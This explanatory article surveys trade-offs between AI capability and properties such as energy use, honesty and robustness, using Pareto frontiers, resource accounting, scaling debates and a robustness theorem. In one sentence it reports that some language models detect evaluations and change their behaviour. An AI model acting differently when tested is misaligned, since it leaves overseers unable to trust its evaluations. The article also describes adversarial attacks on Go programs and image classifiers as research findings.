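# Trade-offs between AI capability gains and other system properties, and frameworks for evaluating them

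## What it means for one property to be gained at the cost of another

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in capability, which is how well they perform tasks, and in other properties people care about, such as electricity use, resistance to attack, honesty, and how easily an engineer can explain their decisions. Developers and journalists mostly rank systems by capability. Many researchers hold that the big advances of the past decade or so made one or more of the other properties worse. Researchers make this claim in separate literatures on energy, privacy, safety, and how the field spends its research money.

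A hospital that wants a cheaper AI system, or a regulator that demands a safer one, would like to know what else will change. But the claim that one property is gained "at the cost of" another can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often not evidence for the others.

### Three readings of the claim

Suppose a company releases a new version of a chatbot that solves more mathematics problems than the old version but also cites more books that do not exist. A critic writes that the company gained mathematical skill at the cost of honesty.

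The critic may only mean that the two changes came together, which we can call the accompaniment reading. Anyone with access to both versions can check this by giving them a set of mathematics questions and a set of questions about books. Comparisons of released models and historical accounts of a field provide this kind of evidence, but they do not explain why honesty fell. The two versions will also differ in their data, their size and many choices that the company never published, and any of these could be responsible. To show that the mathematics training caused the loss, researchers have to train the same model with and without it and keep everything else the same.

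Or the critic may mean that the company put people and computers to work on mathematics when it could have put them to work on honesty. On this diversion reading, honesty may even have risen, but by less than it would have with more attention. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) make a similar criticism of the whole field in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, arguing that the pursuit of ever larger models favours some problems and neglects others, including health, education and the climate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a related pressure on developers to put speed ahead of risk management. Budgets, staff lists and published papers can show where effort went, but the diversion reading also depends on what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere, which these records cannot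 show.

The impossibility reading makes a much stronger claim, that no system could have been as good at mathematics as the new version and as honest as the old one. Testing chatbots cannot establish this, because the next chatbot might have both properties. It takes a mathematical proof, and since a proof covers only the systems that satisfy its assumptions, someone must also check whether real chatbots do. Refuting the claim is much easier, because it takes only one system with both properties.

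None of these readings implies another. A hard limit may do no harm for years if the field is far enough below it for both properties to improve together. A company can understaff honesty research and still release a more honest model. And a loss may accompany a gain only because of carelessness that the company could correct in the next release.

### How developers build a language model

Most of the systems now in dispute are language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides their development into stages. Each stage uses a different mix of resources, which are the inputs needed to build or use a system, such as data, computation, energy and human labour.

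Developers first pretrain the model by running billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, through a large network of simple connected units. Whenever the network predicts badly, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, which researchers call weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular style of behaviour.

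Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on selected examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and the training procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. People can judge the attempts by comparing answers, and automatic checks can judge mathematics and code. Post-training takes less computation than pretraining but a great deal of human labour.

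Both kinds of post-training change weights set during pretraining, and the model uses the same weights for many tasks. Training meant to change one behaviour can therefore disturb others. The alignment tax, the capability a model loses when developers train it to be safer or better behaved, would be an example.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. The extra text requires more computation for each question. The Safety Report reproduces results for one such model, s1, whose scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions rose substantially as researchers allowed it more computation per answer. Some reasoning models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they write. Users of these models can thus choose between better answers and lower energy use without switching models.

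### What a benchmark score stands for

Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon of interest, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school math word problems, and the metric is how many answers exactly match the key. A model that reasons well but writes its answer in the wrong format may still be marked wrong.

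A reported trade-off between capability and honesty is first of all a trade-off between two test scores, so a weakness in either benchmark undermines the claim. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Without either, researchers cannot tell whether a two-point fall is due to chance. Training data may also contain the test questions, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers nonetheless mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

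### Four invented systems

Much of the vocabulary for trade-offs comes from economics, and an example can introduce it. Suppose a clinic has tested four systems that answer medical questions and recorded how often each is right and how much electricity it uses.

| System | Accuracy | Energy per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 watt-hours |
| B | 80% | 200 watt-hours |
| C | 85% | 600 watt-hours |
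| D | 76% | 300 watt-hours |

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measured property and better on at least one. B dominates D because it is four points more accurate and uses 100 watt-hours less. No system dominates A, which uses the least energy, or C, which is the most accurate. No system dominates B either, because A is less accurate and C uses more energy. A, B and C form the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other available system dominates. On a chart with energy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, the frontier rises steeply from A to B and then nearly flattens towards C, with D below it.

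If the clinic currently uses D, it can switch to B and improve both accuracy and energy use. The table shows no drawback to switching, though the changeover will take someone an afternoon. If the clinic already uses B, it can gain five more points of accuracy only by using another 400 watt-hours. It therefore has to trade energy for accuracy if it uses B, but not if it uses D, which is worse than B on both measures.

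Systems like D occur in practice. In *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero played better than two of its predecessors while using less computation and relying less on human games. However, their figures leave out the computation used to generate its practice games.

The exchange rate is how much of one property a user gives up for one unit of another at a given point on the frontier. Between A and B, an extra point of accuracy costs 10 watt-hours. Between B and C it costs 80. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves in repeated cycles, defines a similar quantity for capability and alignment (roughly, how far a system still behaves as its developers intend). After cycle c the ratio is

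(Q_c − Q_0) / GDI_c

where Q_0 is the quality of the system at the start, Q_c its quality after c cycles, and GDI_c the loss of alignment that has built up by then. A large value means that the system gained a lot of capability for each unit of alignment it lost. The ratio runs from the starting point, though, so it is an average over the whole path and can hide a bad last step. The matching average in the clinic's table, from A to C, is about 33 watt-hours per point, which looks tolerable until one notices that the final five points cost 80 each.

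The frontier does not settle which system the clinic should buy. For that it needs a utility function, a rule that turns all of a system's measured properties into one number for a given user. A very simple one is

U = w × accuracy − energy

where w is the number of watt-hours that the user would spend on one more point of accuracy. At w = 5 the best choice is A, at w = 20 it is B, and at w = 100 it is C. D never wins, because B beats it on both terms whatever the weight. But D does not always come last. At w = 20 it scores 1,220, and C, which is on the frontier, scores 1,100. Weighted scores have faults of their own, but this one brings out something that the frontier alone conceals. *Tug of Watts* (2026), a study of energy and accuracy in language models that answer medical questions, makes a related complaint: the frontier offers no way to tell systems that lie just off it from one another,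 or from the frontier system next to them.

Whether one system dominates another also depends on which properties people measure. Suppose D runs on the clinic's own computers and B sends patients' questions to an outside company. Once privacy is counted, B no longer dominates D, and D is back on the frontier. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), which compares AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on developers' work, recommends configurations from a frontier that covers accuracy, energy and delay. A configuration that looks wasteful on energy may be on that frontier because it is fast. With a long enough list of properties, nearly every system ends up on the frontier, so finding trade-offs everywhere may only reflect how many properties were measured.

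A reasoning model with adjustable effort occupies several points on the clinic's chart, one for each level of effort, so a rival can look better or worse depending on which point the tester picks. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises authors to plot each method across its range of settings and compare the resulting frontiers, which also addresses the suspicion that they chose a flattering setting.

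### Moving along a frontier and pushing it outward

The clinic's frontier contains only systems that somebody has already built. Suppose a fifth system, E, comes on the market with 85 per cent accuracy at 180 watt-hours. It dominates B, C and D. Before E existed, buyers choosing between B and C had to weigh five points of accuracy against 400 watt-hours, but new buyers do not. They still face a trade-off between E and A, which uses the least energy, but it is milder. Going from A to E adds 15 points of accuracy for 80 more watt-hours, or a little over 5 watt-hours per point.

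Swapping B for C is a move along the frontier, which gives up some of one property for more of the other at the exchange rate, whereas inventing E pushed the frontier outward. Varoquaux and colleagues apply the same distinction to the state of the art in AI, which they draw as a frontier between task performance and computing resources. They say the advances that make headlines mostly improve performance by using more computation, and they want the field to give equal credit for getting the same performance with less.

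Frontiers of this sort have moved quickly. According to a 2024 estimate cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. At that pace, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 4 to 36 over two years. The report's example is OpenAI's GPT-5, which outperforms the earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks although OpenAI probably used less computation to train it. That comparison covers only training. A comparison of energy per answer might look different, because a model can use some of the computation saved in training on long chains of thought.

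A frontier plotted from one set of results can move when new methods are developed. *Teleodynamic Learning a new Paradigm For Interpretable AI* (2026) plots the energy use and accuracy of its own training runs and describes the frontier among them as "the fundamental trade-off: accuracy costs energy". The runs establish a trade-off among the settings that the researchers tried. Calling it "fundamental" implies that no method could avoid it, and supporting that claim would require an argument that covers untried methods.

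Finding better methods still takes effort that could have gone to other work, so people can still object to the diverted effort after the original trade-off has disappeared. Not every frontier will keep moving, and some may already be close to a limit that a proof could identify. A chart of existing systems looks much the same whether or not a frontier is near such a limit.

### The main positions

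Varoquaux and colleagues argue that the field has sacrificed too much for scale, meaning larger models, more data and more computation. They grant that scale is useful in some cases, but they object that the demand for computation grows faster than performance, and that scaling increases environmental damage, makes data collection more intrusive and concentrates power in a few companies. By their figures, the size of large models doubles every five months, while the price of a gigabyte of memory has hardly changed in a decade. Their argument is mainly about resources and diverted effort, so most of it would still hold if larger models also turned out to be more honest.

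Other researchers reasonably expect capability to bring good properties with it, because a system that understands more should make fewer mistakes and better grasp what people want from it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites some supporting evidence, a 2024 finding by Ren and colleagues that the ranking of models on many safety benchmarks correlates strongly with their general capability. But that finding needs careful interpretation, because Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a common test of social bias, follow rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than they follow rankings on other bias tests. If a safety test partly measures reasoning, models that reason better will look safer on it whether or not they are. Developers often report BBQ-accuracy as their only bias benchmark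 when they release a commercial model.

Others say that the answer depends on the property. In *Trustworthy AI*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) review a dozen or so years of work and find that some desirable properties reinforce each other while others conflict. Protecting people's data, for instance, can make it harder to explain a system's output in detail. Their treatment of robustness, the ability to cope with errors, faulty inputs or unfamiliar data, suggests that even a single property may need to be divided. Coping with unfamiliar conditions, as when a self-driving car trained in sunshine meets rain at night, overlaps with generalization, which is accurate prediction on unseen data, so the two goals largely agree. The evidence on resistance to deliberate attack is more mixed. One study in their review found that algorithms that withstand small changes to their inputs generalize better,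 but others found that training a model against attacks can lower its accuracy on ordinary test data.

Recent language models are similarly uneven. As they became more capable, they became more accurate in one respect, but some also became harder to test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release, reports that hallucinations, or invented facts, have become less common, and that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

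## Historical accounts of what past advances cost

Papers that announce new AI systems report how well the systems perform but seldom report all the resources used to build them. In *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) proposed a method for finding or estimating the missing figures and tried it on programs that play board games and Atari games. Their 2022 revision, *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*, expanded the method's list of resources from eight to ten and added cases on image recognition and voice assistants.

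### Ten resources and a utility function

| Resource | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples, queries, measurements | Live traffic information for a self-driving car |
| Knowledge | Rules and preferences that people supply | How bad each kind of mistake is, for a spam filter |
| Software | Algorithms, libraries, operating system | A logic solver inside a planning program |
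| Hardware | Computers, sensors, motors, batteries | A drone's 3D radar |
| Manipulation | Human intervention | Recalibrating a robot by hand |
| Computation | Use of processors | Comparing a new case with every stored one |
| Network | Communication | A delivery system's link to its drones |
| Time | Calendar time that extra staff cannot shorten | Weeks of waiting for a user's habits to show a pattern |
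| Load | Size of the finished system | The 40 megabytes of one image classifier |
| Energy | Power to build or run the system | The 2.2 watts a voice assistant draws while listening for its name |

The categories overlap. Labelled photographs are data, but because people had to label them, an analyst could also list them under manipulation. The researchers accept this overlap as long as every resource is listed somewhere.

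The list covers anything that costs somebody something during a system's development or use. It leaves out fairness, privacy and transparency, because the researchers class them with trust and ethics and thought that by 2022 the field was neglecting them less. They let analysts add these properties, but none of their own charts includes one. Their accounts can therefore show that a program needed more electricity than its predecessor, but not that it was harder to understand. The exclusion is also hard to defend on the paper's own terms, because the researchers count lost privacy and opaque decisions among the harms that AI imposes on outsiders, and those harms are costs to somebody.

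A user who can put a value on everything can combine performance and resources in a utility function. In its simplest form this is

U = B(ψ) − Σ C_x(r_x)

where ψ is the system's performance, B(ψ) is what that performance is worth to the user, r_x is the amount of resource x that the system uses, and C_x turns that amount into a cost. The clinic's rule in the previous section, w × accuracy − energy, has this form with a single resource. Each resource needs its own cost function because a second week of waiting may hurt far more than a second gigabyte of storage. The formula also assumes that costs simply add up. That assumption fails when one resource is useless without another, as extra chips are to a laboratory with no power to run them.

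Often nobody knows a user's B and C, and they differ between users. A large technology company may pay for far more computation to get a modest speed-up that would be worth little to a student. In such cases the researchers use the Pareto frontier instead.

### Costs over a system's life

Some costs arise once, and others arise each time somebody puts the system to a new use. *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* adds the two kinds together. The total is

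C + C_1 + C_2 + … + C_n

where C is the cost of inventing and building the system and C_j is the cost of adapting it to the jth application or user. The paper's example is speech recognition. Developers trained some early systems once and then spent extra hours adapting them to each user, while more recent systems need no such customization.

Suppose an older speech recognition system costs $1 million to build and $200 to adapt to each user, and a newer one costs $5 million to build and $20 per user. For 1,000 users, the older system costs $1.2 million and the newer one $5.02 million. For 100,000 users, the older system costs $21 million and the newer one $7 million. They break even at about 22,000 users. As the number of users grows, the average cost per user falls towards the adaptation cost of $200 for the older system and $20 for the newer one. A historical account limited to development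 costs would therefore show a fivefold increase and leave out the much lower total cost of serving many users.

Companies can also save money by shifting burdens onto other people. Automated call centres reduced companies' wage bills but left customers waiting and frustrated. The new system may have been more profitable, but it did not dominate the old one once customers' time was counted. Benchmarks rarely measure these burdens.

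### When a line may join two points

Charts of a frontier often connect the systems with straight lines, which implies that a user could choose an intermediate trade-off. Whether this is possible depends on the resource.

Suppose program P scores 60 on a set of games after 100 hours of computation, and program Q scores 80 after 300 hours. A user who flips a coin before each game to decide which program plays will score 70 on average. If each program needs its full training before it can play any game, this mixture takes 400 hours, so Q alone scores higher with less computation. But if the user can train P on half of the games and Q on the other half, the mixture takes 50 plus 150, or 200 hours. Only in that case does the mixture lie on the straight line between P and Q. Otherwise the frontier rises in steps, and a user with 250 hours can score no more than P's 60 points. The amount of software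 needed never averages in this way, because a user who mixes two systems needs the software for both.

### What counts as progress

Under the framework, a new system is progress if it pushes the frontier outward in a region that a known group of users cares about, either by performing better or by using less of some resource. A system slightly below the frontier can also be progress if it is more flexible, so that users can adjust it to make trade-offs that used to require several systems.

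Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also give credit for diversity, because a method that is slightly worse today but radically different may move the frontier later if the leading method stalls. For this reason they valued Atari programs based on planning or on genetic programming, which evolves programs through repeated variation and selection, even though they could not compare every program with the rest.

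Data can show whether a system moved the frontier, at least for the properties that someone measured. It takes judgement to decide whether a method is different enough, and close enough to the frontier, to deserve credit, and a lenient standard could count almost anything as progress.

### The Go programs

The best-known case is a series of board-game programs from DeepMind. Two versions of AlphaGo are named after the professionals they played, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games in a row against professionals. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, and AlphaZero used a similar method to master chess and shogi as well as Go.

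The researchers compared the five programs on playing strength, computation and dependence on people. They measured strength by Elo rating, which rises when a player beats strong opponents. To compare computation across machines, they treated one of Google's second-generation AI chips as equal to 36 graphics processors or 180 ordinary processors. They measured dependence on people by the Elo rating of the players the program had learned from. This measure is crude, because a program that studied ten games by a champion would count as more dependent than one that studied a million games by amateurs.

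On these measures, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero formed the frontier. AlphaGo Zero dominated the earlier Fan and Lee versions. Taken at face value, this was a large advance that made none of the three measures worse. AlphaZero was not on the frontier, yet many people saw it as a breakthrough. *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* attributes this to its generality, since AlphaZero could play three games and its predecessors only one. The chart has no axis for generality, but the life-cycle formula partly captures it, because anyone with AlphaGo who also wanted chess and shogi would have had to pay for two more programs.

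But the chart leaves out the practice games that the programs played against themselves, which took most of the computation for Master, Zero and AlphaZero. Only the AlphaZero paper gave explicit figures for this computation. AlphaGo Zero may have replaced human games with a great deal of computation. If so, it used more of one resource to save another and did not dominate the Fan and Lee versions.

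The frontier also depended on the researchers' figures. In 2018 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues placed AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero on the frontier, but by 2022 they had replaced Lee with Master. Both versions of the paper cover the same five programs, so the change must have come from the estimates or how the researchers handled them.

### A weakness that nobody had recorded

None of these measures covers how a program performs against unusual play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to exploit KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. The opponent uses a cyclic attack: it lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. It can beat KataGo even when KataGo's search makes ten million visits to possible positions before each move. One author, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it without a computer's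 help to convincingly beat various superhuman programs.

According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), humans can easily handle the positions in these attacks correctly. An Elo rating does not reflect the AIs' weakness to them because it summarises results against ordinary opponents.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to KataGo's training. The researchers then trained new attackers, one of which won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. Another won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version, which searched 16 times as much per move in that test. The attack had worked more often on a version without this training, so the defence helped but did not remove the weakness.

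Showing that this weakness is a result of superhuman play would require evidence that weaker programs lacked it. The tests also involved KataGo and other programs, not AlphaGo Zero. Go programs may always have had the weakness, and people may have noticed it only when the programs became so strong that losing to an odd strategy was surprising.

### Atari games, ImageNet and voice assistants

In the Atari case, the programs learned to play dozens of old video games from images of the screen. The researchers plotted the programs' typical scores against computation. The frontier consisted of versions of REACTOR, an early program called Best Linear, and ES FF, which trained for an hour. The frontier can include straight lines between programs because a user could train one program for half the games and another for the rest. The researchers also found that the field showed some disregard for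 computation at first and more concern with efficiency later.

Many of the computation figures are rough estimates. Where a paper gave no training time, the researchers inferred one from the type of method or from follow-up work. The conversion to processor-days in an appendix to *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* also appears to ignore the number of parallel workers. The appendix lists the program Gorila with 100 workers, four days on graphics processors and a total of 20 processor-days, and DQN with one worker, eight days and 40 processor-days. This would understate the computation used by every program that trained in parallel, including REACTOR.

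The appendix does not reproduce the frontier either. It gives ES FF a score of 40 after 0.04 processor-days and Best Linear a score of 14 after 17 processor-days, so on these figures ES FF scored higher with less computation. Best Linear belongs on a frontier only if the frontier also accounts for another factor, such as data, because Best Linear trained on 150,000 frames of play and ES FF trained on a billion.

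ImageNet, a contest in sorting pictures into 1,000 categories, shows more clearly why costs belong in a history. Error rates fell for several years after the neural network AlexNet made its breakthrough in 2012. From about 2017, many new networks were designed for phones and other devices with little computing power. They made more errors than the best existing networks, so they look like failures on a chart of error against date. When researchers also considered computation and power use, small networks such as MobileNet joined the larger Inception and DenseNet networks on the frontier. The researchers had to leave out many other networks because some papers reported training time, others reported operations per image, and testing methods differed between groups.

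Other researchers have asked how much less computation the same result takes as methods improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate by Hernandez and Brown that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by 97.7 per cent, a factor of about 43, between 2012 and 2019. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, would give a factor of about 11 over seven years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) adds that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, so the cost of matching AlexNet fell even faster.

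No frontier could be drawn for the voice assistants Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant, because the companies' documentation gave none of the resource figures needed. The analysis turned to outside reviews instead. In one test of about 5,000 questions, Google Assistant on phones attempted almost 80 per cent and got over 90 per cent of those right. Alexa went from attempting about 20 per cent of the questions in 2017 to more than 50 per cent a year later. Outside measurements also showed that the devices in people's homes use less than a dollar's worth of electricity a month. But much of the work happens on the companies' servers, and the companies rarely disclose how much energy those use, so outsiders had almost no way to learn what resources the improvement had required.

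### The argument against scale

*Green AI*, a 2019 essay by Schwartz, Dodge, Smith and Etzioni, contrasts "Green AI", which treats efficiency as a goal alongside accuracy, with "Red AI", which uses more and more computation to improve accuracy. The essay describes the computation needed to produce a research result as proportional to E × D × H, where E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of experiments that researchers run to tune the settings. H is easy to overlook because a paper may report the computation used in the final training run but omit the hundred runs before it.

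Their formula estimated the cost of producing a result, at a time when few people used large language models. Running models has since become a large part of AI's energy use and emissions. Varoquaux and colleagues cite estimates that this accounts for about a third of Meta's AI-related carbon footprint and 60 per cent of Google's AI-related energy use.

Varoquaux and colleagues write that in 2013 a games console had enough computing power to train an AI model in a day, and that by 2020 training had outgrown the largest supercomputers. At the pace they measured between 2018 and 2024, large models become about 110 times bigger every three years and average models about 33 times bigger. They also cite Thompson and colleagues, who extrapolated from 1,527 research papers that reducing the error rate on ImageNet to 5 per cent would take 567 times more computation.

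They argue that the returns often do not justify such growth. On tests of medical imaging, computer vision and text processing, performance levelled off as models grew, and it varied as much among models of similar size as between models of different sizes. In one study of patients who had surgery for epilepsy, a simple statistical method predicted whether seizures would return as well as deep learning did. For data in tables, the kind most businesses have, methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and run much faster. The travel company Booking.com found that beyond a certain point, better models stopped adding value.

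Efficiency gains may not reduce the total resources that AI consumes, because people may use a more efficient technology so much more that total consumption rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century observation about coal. AlexNet was a gain in efficiency, showing that a few graphics processors could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors, but researchers then used far more graphics processors.

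Much of this supports the diversion reading, which holds that effort spent on scale could have gone elsewhere. Varoquaux and colleagues give an example from peer review. A reviewer of a paper on calibration (the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right) asked the authors to test whether the problem would disappear with larger models and more data. Few university laboratories can afford that experiment. However, this is only one review, so it doesn't establish how common such requests are, and nobody knows what researchers would have discovered with the money that went into scale.

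Some of the figures are also less reliable than they look. Developers often do not publish what a model cost to train or run, so Varoquaux and colleagues estimated missing values statistically from other features, such as a model's size and date. Their curves of training cost and cost per query therefore partly reflect those estimates. Their charts of performance levelling off mostly measure scale by model size or training time, so the charts are a poor guide to reasoning models, which can improve without getting larger.

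The paper's evidence supports only the claim in its body, that scale is one of many factors in performance improvements. This is more modest than the abstract's claim to refute the assumption "that performance improvements are driven by increased scale".

Other researchers have defended the importance of scale, though the strongest defences predate the paper by Varoquaux and colleagues. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) looks back at machine translation and concludes that data and computation were the dominant factors in system performance. Each equal gain in translation quality required doubling the training data. *Position* (2023) cites evidence that larger models tend to do better even with the same design and training data, a cleaner comparison than one between unrelated models. It also warns that when developers add cleaner and more varied text, the improvement may come from the knowledge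 in the text rather than from scale.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. If every equal gain in performance takes twice as much data, scaling works but has steeply diminishing returns. They disagree about whether the next gain is worth the extra resources, which depends on the task. For a hospital that predicts seizures, a larger model may add nothing. Later papers take positions in between. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) calls scale necessary but insufficient to explain recent progress, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), responding directly to Varoquaux and colleagues, concludes that developers should neither scale up by default nor always avoid it.

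### Why prices fall while bills rise

On ImageNet, matching AlexNet became much cheaper, while setting a new record was expected to become far more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found both trends among language models.

They collected the lowest listed prices for using many models between April 2024 and November 2025. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. The researchers multiplied these prices by the number of tokens that each model had used on a benchmark. This matters because a reasoning model may charge little per token and still be expensive to use if it writes a great many of them. They then fitted the equation

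log(price) = β_0 + β_1 × logit(score) + β_2 × time + ε

where logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), a scale on which improvements near 100 per cent count for more, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The coefficient β_2 measures how fast the price of a given score changes.

| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, frontier models | 90% interval | Yearly price fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
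| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

A model counts as "frontier" here if no earlier model had both a better score and a lower price. The software result rests on only 13 observations, and its interval includes the possibility of no fall. Choosing frontier models also favours a steep decline, because a model qualifies only by improving on its predecessors in score or price. Among all models with openly available weights, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval again includes the possibility of no change.

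Cheaper hardware and competition between providers explain some of the decline. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models on the frontier, which leave less room for profit because anyone can host them. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining decline was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

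Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold because they concern different systems. Suppose computation for a given task becomes ten times cheaper, but beating the record takes a hundred times as much of it. The new record then costs ten times what the old one did, while anyone content with the old score pays a tenth of the earlier price. In the terms of the clinic example, new methods pushed the frontier outward, and the developers at its expensive end also moved further along it. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model in a high-effort setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

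A rising score can therefore partly reflect rising spending. Frontier models' science scores improved by 1.30 logit units a year, where one unit is roughly the step from 50 to 73 per cent, or from 73 to 88. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price of running the benchmark constant, scores improved by only 0.68 units a year, about half as much. In mathematics the rate fell less, from 2.6 to 2.2 units a year. The researchers suggest that mathematics and software gained more from reinforcement learning, which does not directly raise the cost of each answer.

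The estimate of one half is uncertain. When the researchers looked only at the seven models that had set a new record on the science questions, holding price constant made no difference. But seven models is a very small sample, and the later ones probably had higher prices, in which case the method could not separate the effect of spending from the effect of time.

These figures are also prices, which are only a rough guide to the resources used. A provider can cut its price by accepting a smaller profit, and the price of an answer does not show how much the developer spent on training or how much electricity the answer used. The data end in November 2025. Researchers still rely on them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient, and gives half the weight to the threefold figure from Gundlach and colleagues.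 That figure has a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. At the low end, the computation needed for a given score would take more than five years to fall tenfold, and at the high end it would take a little over one year.

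## Mathematical results on conflicting properties

Showing that a conflict is unavoidable takes a proof whose assumptions hold for real systems, which the histories in the previous section could not provide. Such proofs are about exactly defined quantities, which may differ from what people mean by words such as "fairness" or "safety".

### Accuracy and robustness

An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel an image by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A classifier's standard accuracy is the share of ordinary images it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each image within a set limit. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter training images as an attacker would and teach the classifier to label them correctly.

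This defence often lowers standard accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They measured robust accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Ordinary training gave 92.2 per cent standard accuracy and zero robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 79.6 per cent and 41.9 per cent. They also constructed a simple task in which no training method can achieve high robust accuracy without lowering standard accuracy.

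In this task a classifier predicts a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one reliable feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51 per cent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the reliable feature, which is right 95 per cent of the time.

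An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average then points to the wrong label 99.9 per cent of the time. The same shift is far too small to change the sign of the reliable feature.

The limit on all classifiers follows from two error rates. Let u be a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs whose reliable feature is right, and v its error rate on ordinary inputs whose reliable feature is wrong. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

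pu + (1 − p)v ≤ δ

After the attack, an input whose reliable feature is right looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier errs on such inputs with probability v, and here an "error" means choosing the true label. If the reliable feature is wrong too, everything points to the wrong label, and the classifier chooses the true one with probability u. Its robust accuracy against this attack is therefore pv + (1 − p)u. Multiplying the standard error by p/(1 − p) gives pv + p²u/(1 − p), which is at least as large as the robust accuracy whenever p is at least one half. Hence

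robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19.

| Standard accuracy of at least | Robust accuracy of at most |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

Each extra point of standard accuracy lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy by 19 points. Relying on the weak features over the reliable one helps in the 5 per cent of ordinary cases where the reliable feature is wrong, but hurts in the 95 per cent of attacked cases where it is right. More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the task itself.

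The theorem applies only when the reliable feature is imperfect and the attack is large enough to reverse the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues offer it as a possible explanation of the trade-off in real networks, but their experiments include exceptions. On handwritten digits, against a fairly weak attack, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 29 to 95 per cent and left standard accuracy at about 99.3 per cent. When training data were scarce, it sometimes improved standard accuracy as well.

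### Do real images fit the assumptions?

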